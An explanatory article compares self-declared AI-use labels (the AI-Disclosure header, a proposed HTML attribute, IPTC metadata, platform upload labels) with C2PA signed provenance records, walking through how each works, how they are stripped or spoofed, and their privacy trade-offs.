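# Self-declared labels and cryptographic proof for disclosing AI-generated content

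## What are self-declared labels and cryptographic proof?

AI disclosure means telling people, or the software they use, that generative AI produced all or part of a text, picture, recording or video. The two main methods are self-declared labels and signed provenance. A self-declared label is a statement about AI use by the creator or publisher, such as "made with AI" under a picture, with nothing attached that lets anyone else check it. Signed provenance is a record of where the content came from and what happened to it afterwards, with a digital signature that exposes later tampering. The leading standard for signed provenance comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and records that follow it are known publicly as Content Credentials. The choice between the two methods became a practical matter for many companies on 2 August 2026, when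 transparency rules took effect in both the European Union and California.

### From generator to reader

In July 2026 social media users shared a fake picture of Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hugging the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Early copies had a case number and a document number on them, as if they came from US government files, and a German caption placed the scene at a BlackRock investor event in New York in 2014. Lead Stories' fact-check *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026) found that neither number matches anything in the US Justice Department's Epstein library, and that the earliest copies contain an invisible watermark that points to Google's AI. On 5 September an account on X posted the picture again, with a caption that called Epstein one of the chancellor's "former buddies" and did not mention AI.

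A picture like this can pass through a generator, an editing program and a platform before a reader sees it, and a disclosure can be added or lost at each step.

The company that runs the generator can mark a file before anyone else touches it, as Google did with its watermark in the Merz picture. OpenAI adds both a watermark and a signed record to each image from ChatGPT, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The record is in the file's metadata (data stored with a file that programs do not normally display). OpenAI explains that users who want a visible notice have to ask for one in the prompt. Other generators add less. Midjourney, for example, attached no signed record as of August 2026, according to Katz's *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (2026). Katz has a stake in signed records as head of policy at Encypher,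 a company that builds provenance infrastructure.

Suppose the picture's maker then touched it up with a generative tool in Photoshop. Adobe would automatically attach C2PA metadata, which users cannot turn off, but would not add a visible label. If the maker instead cropped the picture in a program that does not support C2PA, any existing record might become out of date. Some publishers do not want this automatic metadata. The anoni.net community's *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) reports that in November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, because its AI features work "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can leave metadata identifying their photographs as AI-generated.

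Platforms often discard a file's metadata when it is uploaded, which is known as stripping, and a screenshot doesn't copy the metadata at all. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels. If signed metadata arrives intact, the platform decides whether to show users anything. The upload is also the easiest time to add a self-declared label, since the person posting only has to type a sentence, but the account on X typed something else instead.

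The reader sees the caption and any label the platform displays. To learn more, someone has to suspect the picture and check it. OpenAI runs a public page that checks an uploaded file for the company's own signed metadata and watermark. OpenAI warns that a "not detected" result does not rule out AI generation, because the marks may have been lost or another company's model may have made the picture. Lead Stories published its check of the Merz fake in September, but the picture had been circulating since July.

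### How the marks work

Metadata is like the names and date written on the back of a printed photograph. A screenshot loses the metadata, much as a photocopy of the front loses the writing on the back.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a single pixel gives a different one. C2PA compares a file and its record to two jigsaw pieces that stop fitting if either is altered, even slightly. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a forger who alters a picture can compute its new hash and replace the one in the record.

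That is why the record also needs a digital signature. The signer uses a secret number, called the private key, to compute the signature from the record, including the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make it.

Someone who checks a digital signature still needs to know whose key made it. A certificate ties a public key to a name and, like a passport, comes from an issuer that checks who the holder is and vouches for them. Anyone who uses the web already relies on certificates. C2PA notes that an issuer verified its control of the address c2pa.org before the coalition could run its own secure site. Content Credentials use the same certificate technology, C2PA (2025) explains, and the software that checks them keeps a trust list of the issuers whose signatures it accepts.

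A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself that a matching detector can read. It is like the pattern in a banknote's paper, which shows against the light and can't be peeled off like a sticker. (What companies call a "visible watermark", a logo or line of text on the picture, is a visible label.) OpenAI's reason for using a watermark and metadata together is that the watermark better survives changes such as screenshots, while the metadata can hold more information.

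A C2PA record combines these parts in a manifest, a signed bundle of statements about one file. A successful check establishes that nobody has altered the file or the statements since the signing, and that the signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on the trust list. C2PA explains in its explainer that the check does not establish that the statements are true.

### Two distinctions that people run together

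A disclosure can be machine-readable without being verifiable, and whether people can see it is a separate question. *AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026) proposed the AI-Disclosure header, a line that a web server would send ahead of a page to give the degree of AI involvement in a form that software can parse. Browsers do not normally display such lines, so most readers would not see it. Software could read the header but could not confirm that it is true, because whoever runs the server can put any value in it. Abaris concedes that the field can be "trivially spoofed".

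| | A person can see it | Software can read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | A caption reading "made with AI" | The AI-Disclosure header on a web page |
| **Provable** | A "cr" badge that opens a signed record the software has checked | A C2PA manifest in a photograph's metadata |

The badge in the bottom-left cell counts as provable only when the reader's software or the platform has verified the record behind it. Anyone can paste a copy of the badge onto a picture, so a badge that is part of the picture itself is a self-declared label and may be false.

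Watermarks are harder to place in the table, though they belong nearer the provable row than the declared one. They are machine-readable, and an outsider with access to the detector can test for one, which nobody can do with a caption. But a watermark need not include a signature or a history, and it carries much less information than a manifest.

### Four tests

Comparing the two kinds of disclosure requires something to count.

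**Adoption** is the share of AI-generated items that still have a disclosure when they reach a reader. To measure it, a researcher needs a sample of items known to be AI-generated, because a count of labelled posts doesn't show how many AI-generated posts have no label. It helps to count disclosures both when files leave the generator and after a platform publishes them, because the difference shows how many were lost in between.

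**Enforceability** is the share of known violations that a regulator could find, pin on a responsible party and prove, at a cost it could bear across many cases. A violation is either an omission, where someone publishes AI-generated content without a required disclosure, or a false declaration, where the disclosure is untrue.

**Resistance to gaming** is how much effort it takes to remove a true disclosure or get a false one accepted. To measure it, testers give people with ordinary software a set of files, ask them to do each task, and record how many succeed and how long they take. Getting a false disclosure accepted takes seconds with the AI-Disclosure header, because "none" is one of its permitted values.

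**Reader comprehension** is the share of readers who, after seeing a disclosure, can correctly state what it means for the content in front of them. The same test should include items with no disclosure, because readers draw conclusions from those too. An accurate mark can still be misunderstood. On 28 November 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of his father watching a football game. It contained the watermark that OpenAI's tools leave, and people asked whether it was real. Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the background, and posted a version with those photos blocked out. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) describes running both versions through OpenAI's checker, which found the watermark only in the first. That result is consistent with Khanna's account. If his account is right,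 the watermark was accurate, but a reader who took it to mean "fake" would be wrong. OpenAI claims only that a positive result means one of its tools likely "processed" the content, which could mean anything from blurring a corner to inventing the whole scene.

### Wide use against strong proof

The argument for plain labels is that a label most people use does more good than a proof few people use. Typing a caption is free, and a header is one more line for a server to send. Signing is harder to arrange. The C2PA standard is free to use, but C2PA states that a company that wants a signing certificate under the coalition's programme must put its product through an evaluation and complete legal onboarding.

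A reader can infer much more from a missing mark when most AI-generated pictures carry one. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 pictures, half are AI-generated. If honest labels cover 80% of the AI pictures, 100 of the 600 unlabelled pictures are AI, or one in six. If signed records cover only 10% of them, 450 of the 950 pictures without a record are AI, or nearly half.

But the missing 20% are not a random sample, because people who want to deceive are the ones who leave the label off. A reader who has learned to be less wary of unlabelled pictures will therefore be less wary of the deceptive ones. The problem gets worse if those people add a label stating that no AI was involved, because readers used to honest labels will then trust the fakes.

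I think the reply is a strong argument against labels but only partly supports signed records.

A cryptographic signature is better than an unsigned label for showing that material is authentic, but someone passing off a fake won't volunteer an admission in either form. An honest photographer and a forger can both type "no AI used", but the forger cannot easily copy the signature that the photographer's camera adds to its pictures. Much of Katz's case for signing rests on this difference. Katz argues that once cameras sign by default, fabricated pictures with no record, or a suspicious one, will attract more scrutiny.

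C2PA maintains that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which nobody can do with today's technology. Katz, a supporter, nonetheless counts false statements in manifests among the known weaknesses, as well as pointing a signing camera at a deepfake on a screen. These positions are compatible because cryptography stops outsiders from altering a signed record unnoticed or signing with someone else's key, but signers can still put false information in their own records.

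The main self-declared proposals are intended to complement cryptographic signing. Abaris describes the header as complementary to C2PA and directs anyone who needs high assurance to the signed standard. Weekly (2026) proposed a similar label for individual parts of a web page, so that a human-written article and an AI-generated sidebar can each have their own. Weekly also means it to complement C2PA and summarizes the difference as "voluntary declaration vs. cryptographic verification". Abaris and Weekly now chair W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, a forum at the web's main standards body.

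Sources agree less about how readers should interpret content with no disclosure. According to Abaris, a missing header implies nothing about AI use. C2PA likewise asks people not to judge an item's trustworthiness purely by whether it has Content Credentials. Katz, however, expects people to trust content without credentials less as signing spreads, and welcomes this because it would give people a reason to keep the record attached. That change depends on adoption that had not happened by August 2026, when Apple had still not committed to the standard. Katz also accepts that until signing is widely adopted, a missing manifest proves little by itself.

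## How does a self-declared label work?

A publisher can declare AI use in the response a web server sends with a page, the page's code, an image file's metadata or a platform's upload form. In each case, someone picks a value from a short list, and software passes the value on without checking it.

### One news page in two formats

Imagine a news page with an article that a reporter wrote and, beside it, a summary of the article that an AI model wrote. The AI-Disclosure header would be one of the lines that the newspaper's server sends ahead of the page. A shortened version of the example in Abaris's draft looks like this:

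```
AI-Disclosure: mode=ai-originated; provider="OpenAI"; reviewed-by="editorial-team"
```

The `mode` key holds the disclosure, and the rest is optional. It has four possible values:

- `none`: AI had no part in creating the content or substantively changing it.
- `ai-modified`: people created most of the content, and AI helped with it or altered it.
- `ai-originated`: AI wrote the core of it, and a person then reviewed, edited or guided it.
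- `machine-generated`: AI wrote most or all of it, with little or no human review.

The server would send `AI-Disclosure: mode=ai-modified` with the news page, because Abaris lists summaries of human-written text as an example of that mode. This label is accurate, but the newspaper would send the same one if the page had no summary and AI had polished every paragraph of the article. The header applies to the whole response, so it cannot show which part of the page AI wrote. The newspaper could serve the summary as a separate file with its own header, but few publishers would rebuild a page to make the label more precise.

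Weekly's proposal solves this problem by putting the label in the page's HTML, the code that sets out its structure. An attribute called `ai-disclosure` can go on any element of the page, and a tag at the top can describe the page as a whole:

```html
<meta name="ai-disclosure" content="mixed">

<article ai-disclosure="none">
  <h1>Why the Northgate bridge closed</h1>
  <p>Inspectors first reported cracks in March...</p>
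</article>

<aside ai-disclosure="ai-generated">
  <p>In brief: cracks forced the bridge to close...</p>
</aside>
```

The labels let software distinguish the reporter's work from the model's. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, the AI Content Disclosure Community Group's current draft of the proposal, lets elements inherit a value from the element around them, so the newspaper doesn't have to mark every paragraph.

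Search Engine Journal's *Why Proposal To Label Sections Of AI Generated Content Is Controvesial* objects that `<aside>` is meant for material only indirectly related to the main text, which a summary is not. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it only slightly weakens the proposal, because the attribute works equally well on a neutral element. A more serious gap came up in March 2026 at a meeting of W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026). Websites increasingly use AI to write alt text, the description of a picture that screen readers speak aloud to blind users. The proposed attribute can't label alt text, because alt text is also an attribute and one attribute can't be attached to another.

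Weekly described the HTML values as aligned with the header's. They mostly are, but the definitions that Search Engine Journal reported produce some mismatches:

| How the text came about | Header | HTML attribute |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it without AI | `none` | `none` |
| A person wrote it and AI edited it | `ai-modified` | `ai-assisted` |
| AI wrote it and a person reviewed it | `ai-originated` | `ai-generated` |
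| AI wrote it from a person's prompt and nobody reviewed it | `machine-generated` | `ai-generated` or `autonomous` |
| AI summarized a human-written article and an editor reviewed the summary | `ai-modified` | `ai-generated` |

### Images and uploads

Suppose the newspaper adds an AI-made illustration. The picture can have its own label in a metadata field called Digital Source Type, which the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains. For a picture that is entirely AI-made, the entry is:

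```
Digital Source Type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
```

A picture that combines AI-made parts with other material gets `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` instead. C2PA manifests use the same vocabulary, so the same value can be an unsigned declaration in one file and part of a signed record in another. IPTC's field is voluntary, unlike the metadata field that Chinese law requires.

Publishers can also put the IPTC value in the web page that shows the picture. Drupal, a free system for running websites, has an add-on module that puts the value in a block of structured data for search engines and other software. Drupal's *What machines see* notes that this block is lost when someone saves the image, whereas a value inside the file stays with the copy until a platform strips it.

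Platforms usually ask creators about AI use in the upload form. YouTube, Meta and TikTok all ask creators to add labels, according to Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content*. Rubra, a smaller site for creators, introduced three options on 2 December 2026, which its *AI Transparency Labels for Your Content* (2026) lists as "AI Generated", "AI Modified" and "AI Partially Involved". The platform stores the answer and displays the label itself, so stripping the file's metadata doesn't remove the label from the original post. Someone who downloads the video and posts it elsewhere has to answer the question again.

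A platform can also add a label that the creator left off. Satish M (2026) reports in *AI Labels Everywhere* that YouTube began automatically labelling some undisclosed photorealistic AI content in 2026. So a viewer who sees a label on YouTube can't assume that the creator supplied it.

### Assisted or generated?

The header and the HTML attribute both classify content mainly by whether a person or an AI did the original writing. At the March meeting, Max Gendler, a co-chair of the interest group, raised a case that is hard to classify, in which someone writes rough bullet points and has an AI turn them into a finished memo. Weekly agreed that this was "probably the fuzziest part of the proposal" and wondered whether the test should be who wrote the first draft. Gendler replied that a first draft can take very different forms.

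Two honest newspapers could easily label a story made this way differently. One might choose `ai-assisted` because its reporter gathered every fact and decided what to include, while the other might choose `ai-generated` because the AI wrote every sentence. A regulator would struggle to call either choice a false declaration.

Other scales set the boundaries between levels differently. *Adding AI Usage Metadata to JSON-LD Structured Data* (2026) describes one blog's own scale from 0 to 3, where the top level is for mostly AI-generated posts that a person then edited. If a writer starts from an AI draft and replaces two thirds of it, the header's value is `ai-originated` because AI wrote the core first. The same post would probably be a 2, "co-drafting", on the blog's scale because the writer wrote most of the final text. Rubra's second and third labels also overlap, so a holiday photo with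 an AI-made sky could be "modified" or "partially involved".

The boundary between `none` and `ai-modified` is also unclear. Abaris lists AI grammar checking as an example of `ai-modified` but defines `none` as no use of AI in creation or "substantive modification". An article in which a grammar tool moved four commas seems to meet both definitions. If one newspaper labels every grammar-checked article and another doesn't label any, a reader comparing the two will conclude that the first uses far more AI.

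The HTML draft has since added the condition that `ai-assisted` asserts that human review took place. This makes the label more informative, but it leaves no obvious value for a column that an automatic copy-editor changed after the writer last looked at it. The opposite problem, a value that covers too much, came up when a participant in the March meeting asked about content from databases and sensors. Weekly thought `autonomous` would fit, since nobody reviews such content before publication. Another participant objected that the label would then no longer be an AI disclosure. It's hard to disagree, because a page of thermometer readings would get the same label as an AI essay that nobody had reviewed.

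### What a missing label means

A missing HTML label, like a missing header, means "unknown" rather than "no AI", so a newspaper that wants credit for human writing has to label it `none`. The word is a poor choice because, as one participant in the March meeting noticed, `ai-disclosure="none"` looks like a statement that there is no disclosure. In HTML, software also has to check the surrounding elements before treating a paragraph as unlabelled, since the paragraph may have inherited a value.

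Drupal's developers ran into a similar ambiguity. Their module adds a tag that includes whether the publisher thinks a visible label is legally required, and an earlier version recorded the answer as 1 or 0. A zero could mean that an editor had assessed the page and found that no label was due, or that nobody had assessed it. The module now spells out the answer:

```html
<meta name="ai-disclosure" content="ai_summarized; required=undetermined; icon=ai_generated">
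```

A label can also go missing by accident. Joseph (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Labels in Drupal*, tested the module on a local site and found that one page layout kept the metadata but dropped the visible label, because its template left out the field that displays the label. An editor who had filled in the disclosure correctly would have had no reason to suspect that readers couldn't see it. Adding the module's compact label to the template fixed the problem.

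### Spoofing and the "evil bit"

Abaris warns that the header is easy to spoof and has no integrity protection, so nothing in it would reveal a change. Intermediaries between the server and the reader can alter it unless the page travels over a secure connection such as HTTPS. Abaris therefore forbids software to rely on the header's presence or absence for any security-critical decision, and advises treating the header as untrusted input.

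Critics of self-declared labels compare them to the "evil bit". On April Fools' Day 2003, the security researcher Steven Bellovin published a mock internet standard under which attackers would set one bit in their malicious data to 1 so that firewalls could recognize and discard it. The joke is that attackers would never do this, and critics expect that people who use AI to deceive won't label their content either.

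The proposal's defenders reply that `rel=nofollow`, another HTML mark, became common even though it is also voluntary. Google introduced it in 2005 because spammers were leaving links in blog comments to raise their own sites in search results. When a blog adds `nofollow` to a link, search engines don't count the link as a recommendation.

The `nofollow` analogy shows that a mark with no proof behind it can spread, but AI labels differ in who applies them. Bloggers lost nothing by putting `nofollow` on spammers' links, and blogging software soon did it for them. Publishers have to put AI labels on their own work, possibly to their own disadvantage. The better comparison is with Google's later demand that sites mark links they had been paid to include. Those sites had something to hide, and Google had to find and penalize the ones that broke the rule. The original `nofollow` comparison fits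 AI labels best where a site marks what its users post, or where publishing software fills in the label by default.

Search engines also gave `nofollow` an immediate effect, and AI labels have nothing comparable yet. Fabien Gandon, who chaired the March meeting, warned that great annotation formats had failed before for lack of incentives. He recalled that PICS, an early format for rating web content, did better than the privacy format P3P because search indexing rewarded it. Weekly suggested that pages might gain visibility by disclosing, while regulators punished lies. But if a search engine favoured pages marked `none`, content farms would have a reason to use that label falsely, and the label alone would not help the search engine catch them.

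The evil bit objection is much weaker when the person using the label doesn't need to catch liars. Eden notes in *Metadata for AI Generated Outputs* that training AI models on AI-generated text can degrade them, so companies that collect web pages for training have a reason to want the labels. Each honest label lets such a company leave out an unsuitable page, and a false `none` leaves it no worse off than no label would. The objection still applies to someone looking at a faked photograph of a politician, who needs to know whether that particular publisher is lying.

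### Where the proposals stand

Neither web proposal is a standard. Abaris submitted the header as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can send to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed. The Abaris draft of April 2025 expired that November, and the version of 30 January 2026 was due to expire on 3 August, one day after the EU's transparency rules took effect. Nothing seems to have replaced it.

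The HTML attribute has progressed further. In January 2026, Weekly asked Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, for their positions on it, and opened an entry in Chrome's list of proposed features. The W3C community group formed in February and first met in May. The effort is small, with 15 messages between February and July in W3C's *public-ai-content-disclosure@w3.org Mail Archives*. The group scheduled a vote on its final report for 5 October. Approval would not make the attribute part of the HTML standard, and the draft states that it does not establish browser support.

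Some publishers have started labeling before there is a standard, and their labels already differ. The web developer Giorgio Pagano's article *Drupal and C2PA* (2026) has an `ai-disclosure` tag, the same name used in the W3C group's proposal, but the tag's value, `ai_translated`, is one of the Drupal module's grades and not one of the proposal's values. Another Drupal tool uses the name `ai-origin` instead, according to TheDropTimes' *Universal AI Provider Beta 2 Adds Provenance and Disclosure Tools*. A crawler that looked only for the proposal's tag and values would miss both labels.

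## What does signed provenance prove?

A valid C2PA record proves whose key signed the statements about a file, but not that they are true. Suppose the newspaper with the bridge story makes its illustration in an image generator that supports C2PA, and an editor then retouches the illustration by hand.

### Signing the picture

The steps below follow version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) published in January. C2PA has since released version 2.4, which keeps the same basic structure.

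The generator's software starts by writing statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. The most important one for an AI-made picture is a list of actions. It has one entry so far, simplified here:

```
action:             c2pa.created
when:               2026-11-12T09:30:00Z
softwareAgent:      Example Image Generator 2.0
digitalSourceType:  trainedAlgorithmicMedia
```

The last line contains the same IPTC value that an unsigned label would. The list has to begin with `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened`, so a checker can tell a new picture from a version of an existing one.

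Next, the software computes a hash of the picture and stores it as another assertion. The manifest will be stored in the same file, and adding it would change the file's hash. The software therefore reserves an empty block for the manifest and leaves that block out of the calculation. It also records the block's position so that a checker can skip it.

The software then assembles the claim, a document that lists every assertion with its hash. A signature on the claim therefore protects all the assertions, because a changed assertion will no longer match its listed hash. The signer is responsible for assertions that the claim lists as "created" but not for those it lists as "gathered", which came from another source, such as a user who typed a description.

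The software signs the claim with the generator company's private key and includes the certificate. If it is online, it should also get a time-stamp from a time-stamping authority, a service that certifies that the signature existed at a certain time. A checker can still accept a time-stamped manifest years later, whereas a manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. C2PA (2025) notes that a device that was offline when it signed can add the time-stamp later if the certificate has not expired. Finally, the software writes the finished manifest into the reserved block.

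The newspaper's editor now opens the file in an editing program that supports C2PA and paints out a lamp-post. The program checks the existing manifest, keeps it, and adds a second manifest that includes the result of that check. In outline, the file now contains:

```
Manifest 1   signed with the generator company's key
  created    trainedAlgorithmicMedia
  hash       of the original picture

Manifest 2   signed with the editing company's key
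  opened     the picture that belongs to manifest 1
  edited     humanEdits
  hash       of the retouched picture
```

The hash in the first manifest no longer matches the picture, because some of the original pixels are gone. A checker compares only the latest hash with the picture. It can still confirm that the first manifest is intact, but it has to rely on the editing company's claim that the retouched picture came from the original.

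### Checking the picture

Suppose a reader downloads the illustration and opens it in a checking program. C2PA does not fix the order of the checks, but the program could go through them like this:

1. Recompute the picture's hash, skipping the reserved block, and compare it with the hash in the latest manifest.
2. Recompute each assertion's hash and compare it with the list in the claim.
3. Verify the signature with the public key in the certificate.
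4. Check the time-stamp, the certificate's dates and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
5. Follow the certificate to its issuer, and if necessary to the issuer's own issuer, until the chain reaches the trust list.
6. Report the result.

Each check can fail for innocent or suspicious reasons:

| What the program finds | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The picture's hash doesn't match | Someone changed the file after the signing, or the manifest belongs to another file |
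| An assertion's hash doesn't match the claim | Someone changed that statement after the signing |
| The signature doesn't fit the claim | Someone changed the claim, or signed it with a different key |
| The signature falls outside the certificate's dates | The certificate had already expired, or it expired later and the manifest has no time-stamp |
| The issuer has revoked the certificate | Someone may have stolen the key |
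| The certificate doesn't lead to the trust list | The signer may be an impostor, or an honest developer who never applied |

A failed check is weak evidence of deception. If a platform compresses the illustration to save space, the hash no longer matches, just as it wouldn't if someone had pasted in a different bridge. If the platform strips the manifest, the check can't be run.

C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if it is correctly formed and passes the checks on its signature, dates and revocation, and "trusted" if its certificate also leads to the trust list. People can make their own certificates with any name they like, so a forger could sign a picture in the name of a famous news agency, and the manifest might be valid but would not be trusted.

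If the illustration passes every check, the reader knows that someone with access to the editing company's key signed the second manifest, and that the picture has not changed since. The certificate probably names the company or its program, not the newspaper or the editor. Since version 2.0 of its specification, in January 2024, C2PA has intended its trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software.

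The reader cannot tell from the signed record whether a person did the retouching. The program wrote `humanEdits` because the editor used a tool that the program's developers had classed as manual. If they had misclassified a generative tool, the false entry would still pass every check. The time-stamp has a similar limit. It shows that the signature existed by a certain time, but not how old the picture is, so a photograph from 2015 can get a valid time-stamp today.

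### A self-declared label inside a signed record

The standard now has an assertion specifically for AI disclosure, and part of it is in effect a self-declared label. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how a signer can link the assertion to an action and give details that the source type leaves out. A simplified version for the bridge illustration might be:

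```
modelType:            c2pa.types.model.huggingface.transformers
modelName:            Example Image Generator 2.0
humanOversightLevel:  prompt_guided
```

Only the model type is mandatory. Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto*, a file that defines the assertion for software, lists three standard values for the oversight level: `fully_autonomous`, `prompt_guided` and `human_validated`.

An image generator can reliably record which model it ran and whether somebody typed a prompt, but not whether an editor later looked at the picture carefully enough to count as validating it. A program could offer a tick-box for this, but an editor who never looked could still tick it, so the result would be no easier to verify than `reviewed-by="editorial-team"` in the AI-Disclosure header. Because a person supplied it, it would also seem to belong among the gathered assertions, for which the signer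 takes no responsibility.

Unlike the header, the signature still lets readers detect changes made in transit. If someone changes `fully_autonomous` to `human_validated` on the way to the reader, the check fails. If the signer made the false statement as a created assertion, the signature is also good evidence of who made it. A regulator could use that evidence, but would first have to find out by other means that the statement was false.

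Signers can also declare the origin of other people's material. If the newspaper's editor pastes in an AI-made sky that has no manifest, the editing program can add its own declaration that the sky is AI-generated. It might do so because it called the image generator itself.

A manifest can also specify which part of a file AI changed. C2PA's examples are a rectangle in a photograph where AI removed a tree, and a speaker's face that AI replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video. If Ro Khanna's account of his football photograph is right, a record of the blurred area would have shown that AI had not invented the scene. However, recording the area is optional, and some editing tools don't work in clearly defined areas.

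### Reconnecting a stripped file

C2PA's remedy for stripping is to keep a copy of the manifest elsewhere. The generator company can store the manifest in an online database called a manifest repository and hide an identifier in the picture as a watermark. If a platform strips the metadata, a checking program can read the identifier and retrieve the manifest from the repository. C2PA calls a record that software can recover this way a durable Content Credential.

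A fingerprint does the same job without altering the picture. Software computes it from the picture's features, so, unlike a hash, it changes little when someone shrinks or recompresses the picture. The checking program searches the repository for the closest match. Different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

Both methods work only if someone stored the manifest and the repository is still online. A watermark also has to survive any changes made to the picture. The checking program must search the right repository, but C2PA does not require a central one, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how software should find the right one.

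Even a successfully recovered manifest proves less than an attached one would. The platform's copy has different bytes from the file the company signed, so the hash still doesn't match. The reader can learn where the original came from, but has to judge by eye whether the copy is faithful to it. A thumbnail in the manifest would help, though it might not reveal a small change, such as an altered number on a road sign.

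### What signing costs

Writing a manifest is fairly easy. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that Adobe founded, publishes free open-source tools for it, and the examples in its *Writing assertions and actions* show that a developer can mark a picture as AI-made in a few lines of code. Getting other people's software to trust the signature is harder.

That requires a certificate from an issuer on the trust list. C2PA used to keep an unofficial list internally, but it now runs the official one through a conformance programme, which opened in June 2025. Any certificate issuer that follows C2PA's policy can apply to join the list. The programme includes the evaluation and legal agreement that signing companies face, and it also covers software that checks signatures. C2PA publishes the names of conforming products.

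Signing products also have to meet tiered security requirements for protecting the content, the system that creates the record, and the signing key. Before granting a certificate, the issuer examines the product's design and the security of the actual installation, then records the security level in the certificate. A checker can therefore treat a signature differently depending on how well the product that made it is protected.

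A company has to protect its signing key for as long as the key is in use, because anyone who steals it can sign pictures in the company's name. If the company runs its generator on its own servers, it can keep the key there, out of users' reach. Software that runs on a user's computer is harder to secure, because it has to either store the key on that computer or contact a signing service.

This is a particular problem for open-source developers. If a volunteer project put a shared key in its published code, anyone could copy the key. The project could run a signing service instead, but then it would have to pay for a server and secure it, and the program would no longer work fully offline. The service would also need to tell whether a request came from the original program or from a copy altered to write false statements. A small project can avoid all this by signing with its own certificate,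 but checkers would then report its accurate records as untrusted.

A news site typically makes several copies of each picture, such as a small one for phones and a cropped one for the front page. Each copy has a different hash, so the publishing system has to create and sign a new manifest for every one. If it copies the old manifest instead, the check will fail. The site therefore needs access to a signing key and changes to its image software, even though someone else's generator signed the original. An IPTC label has no hash, so the system can copy it unchanged into every version.

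### Web pages and plain text

Signing works best for files that stay the same after publication, but many web pages change. A news site may assemble a page for each visitor, with different advertisements, recommended articles and comments. A hash of the whole page would be different each time, so the server would have to sign every copy as it sent it. The site could instead sign the article once, before adding it to the page, but the signature would not cover an AI-written summary beside it.

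Version 2.4 of the standard does support web pages and text. The software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements its three methods:

- **Web pages** have the manifest in a `<script>` element, or a `<link>` element.
- **Structured text**, such as source code, has the manifest in a comment or in the block of settings at the top. *c2pa_structured_text*, a similar library, puts marker lines before and after it.
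- **Plain text** has the manifest hidden among the visible characters.

The plain-text method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between different forms of the character before them. Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, has 256 of them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can turn each byte of the manifest into one invisible character. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) described this scheme to Unicode's technical committee in January, without recommending for or against it.

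Unlike ordinary metadata, the hidden manifest can survive copying and pasting. But it can be much larger than the text. A 10,000-byte manifest would add 10,000 invisible characters to a two-line comment, or nearly 40 kilobytes in the usual encoding. The hash also won't match if someone copies the manifest with only part of the text. If an editor pastes two signed passages into one document, a checker will report an error because it finds two manifests. The standard reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*.

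Another option is to keep the manifest separate from the text. C2PA suggests a manifest repository for formats that can't contain a manifest, and a web server can send the manifest's address with a page. However, that address is lost when someone pastes a paragraph from the page into an email.

The W3C group's proposed HTML attribute avoids these problems because it has no hash that must match the page. The newspaper can label the summary once in its page template, and the label stays correct when the advertisements change. Convenience is a stronger argument for self-declared labels on web pages than on pictures. The EU's marking duty also covers AI-generated text.

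### Privacy and control

A photographer at a protest may want to prove that a picture is real without telling the police who took it. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, warns that C2PA metadata can include precise locations and details about creators. It also notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms recognizes that people could lose control of personal information and that others could use the system to suppress speech.

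C2PA's main answer on identity is that a manifest does not have to name a person. Version 2.0 removed the fields for identified humans from the core standard. People who want credit can add a separate statement, which CAWG's *Identity Assertion* defines. It lets a named person or organization document their connection to a file independently of the software that signed it. (CAWG is the Creator Assertions Working Group.)

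People who control their own tools can leave out their name, but an employer or a platform could still insist on it. Leaving it out also may not be enough to stay anonymous. If a camera signs every photograph with its own key, anyone can tell that the photographs came from the same camera. One picture posted under the photographer's real name could then link the photographer to the rest.

Paquin, a member of C2PA's technical working group, acknowledged in June 2025 that the specification still had limits for newsrooms that need to protect journalists or sources. Paquin proposed zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. A photographer could prove that a camera had a certificate from an approved issuer without showing which certificate. Paquin described this as a subject for research, so it doesn't yet help a photographer at a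 protest.

The standard lets software redact a picture's location. When software makes a new version of the picture, it can remove the location from the earlier manifest and leave a note saying so, and the rest of the history can still pass the checks. But the note shows what type of information is missing, and software cannot redact the list of actions or the hash. Redaction also doesn't remove the location from copies of the earlier version that are already online, or from a full manifest in a repository. It is much safer not to record the location in the first place.

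C2PA strongly encourages developers to let people choose whether to include certain information but does not require it, so Adobe can make the metadata compulsory in Photoshop's generative tools. A newer concern is that an AI company can store the user's prompt in the manifest, and prompts may contain personal details, such as a child's name and age in a request for a birthday card. C2PA advises companies to get consent before including prompts.

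People who opt out may also be at a disadvantage. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA metadata can lead people or software to trust content less. C2PA asks people not to judge content on that basis alone, but it can't control how platforms rank posts. If platforms came to favour signed pictures, people with the best reasons to stay anonymous would lose the most.

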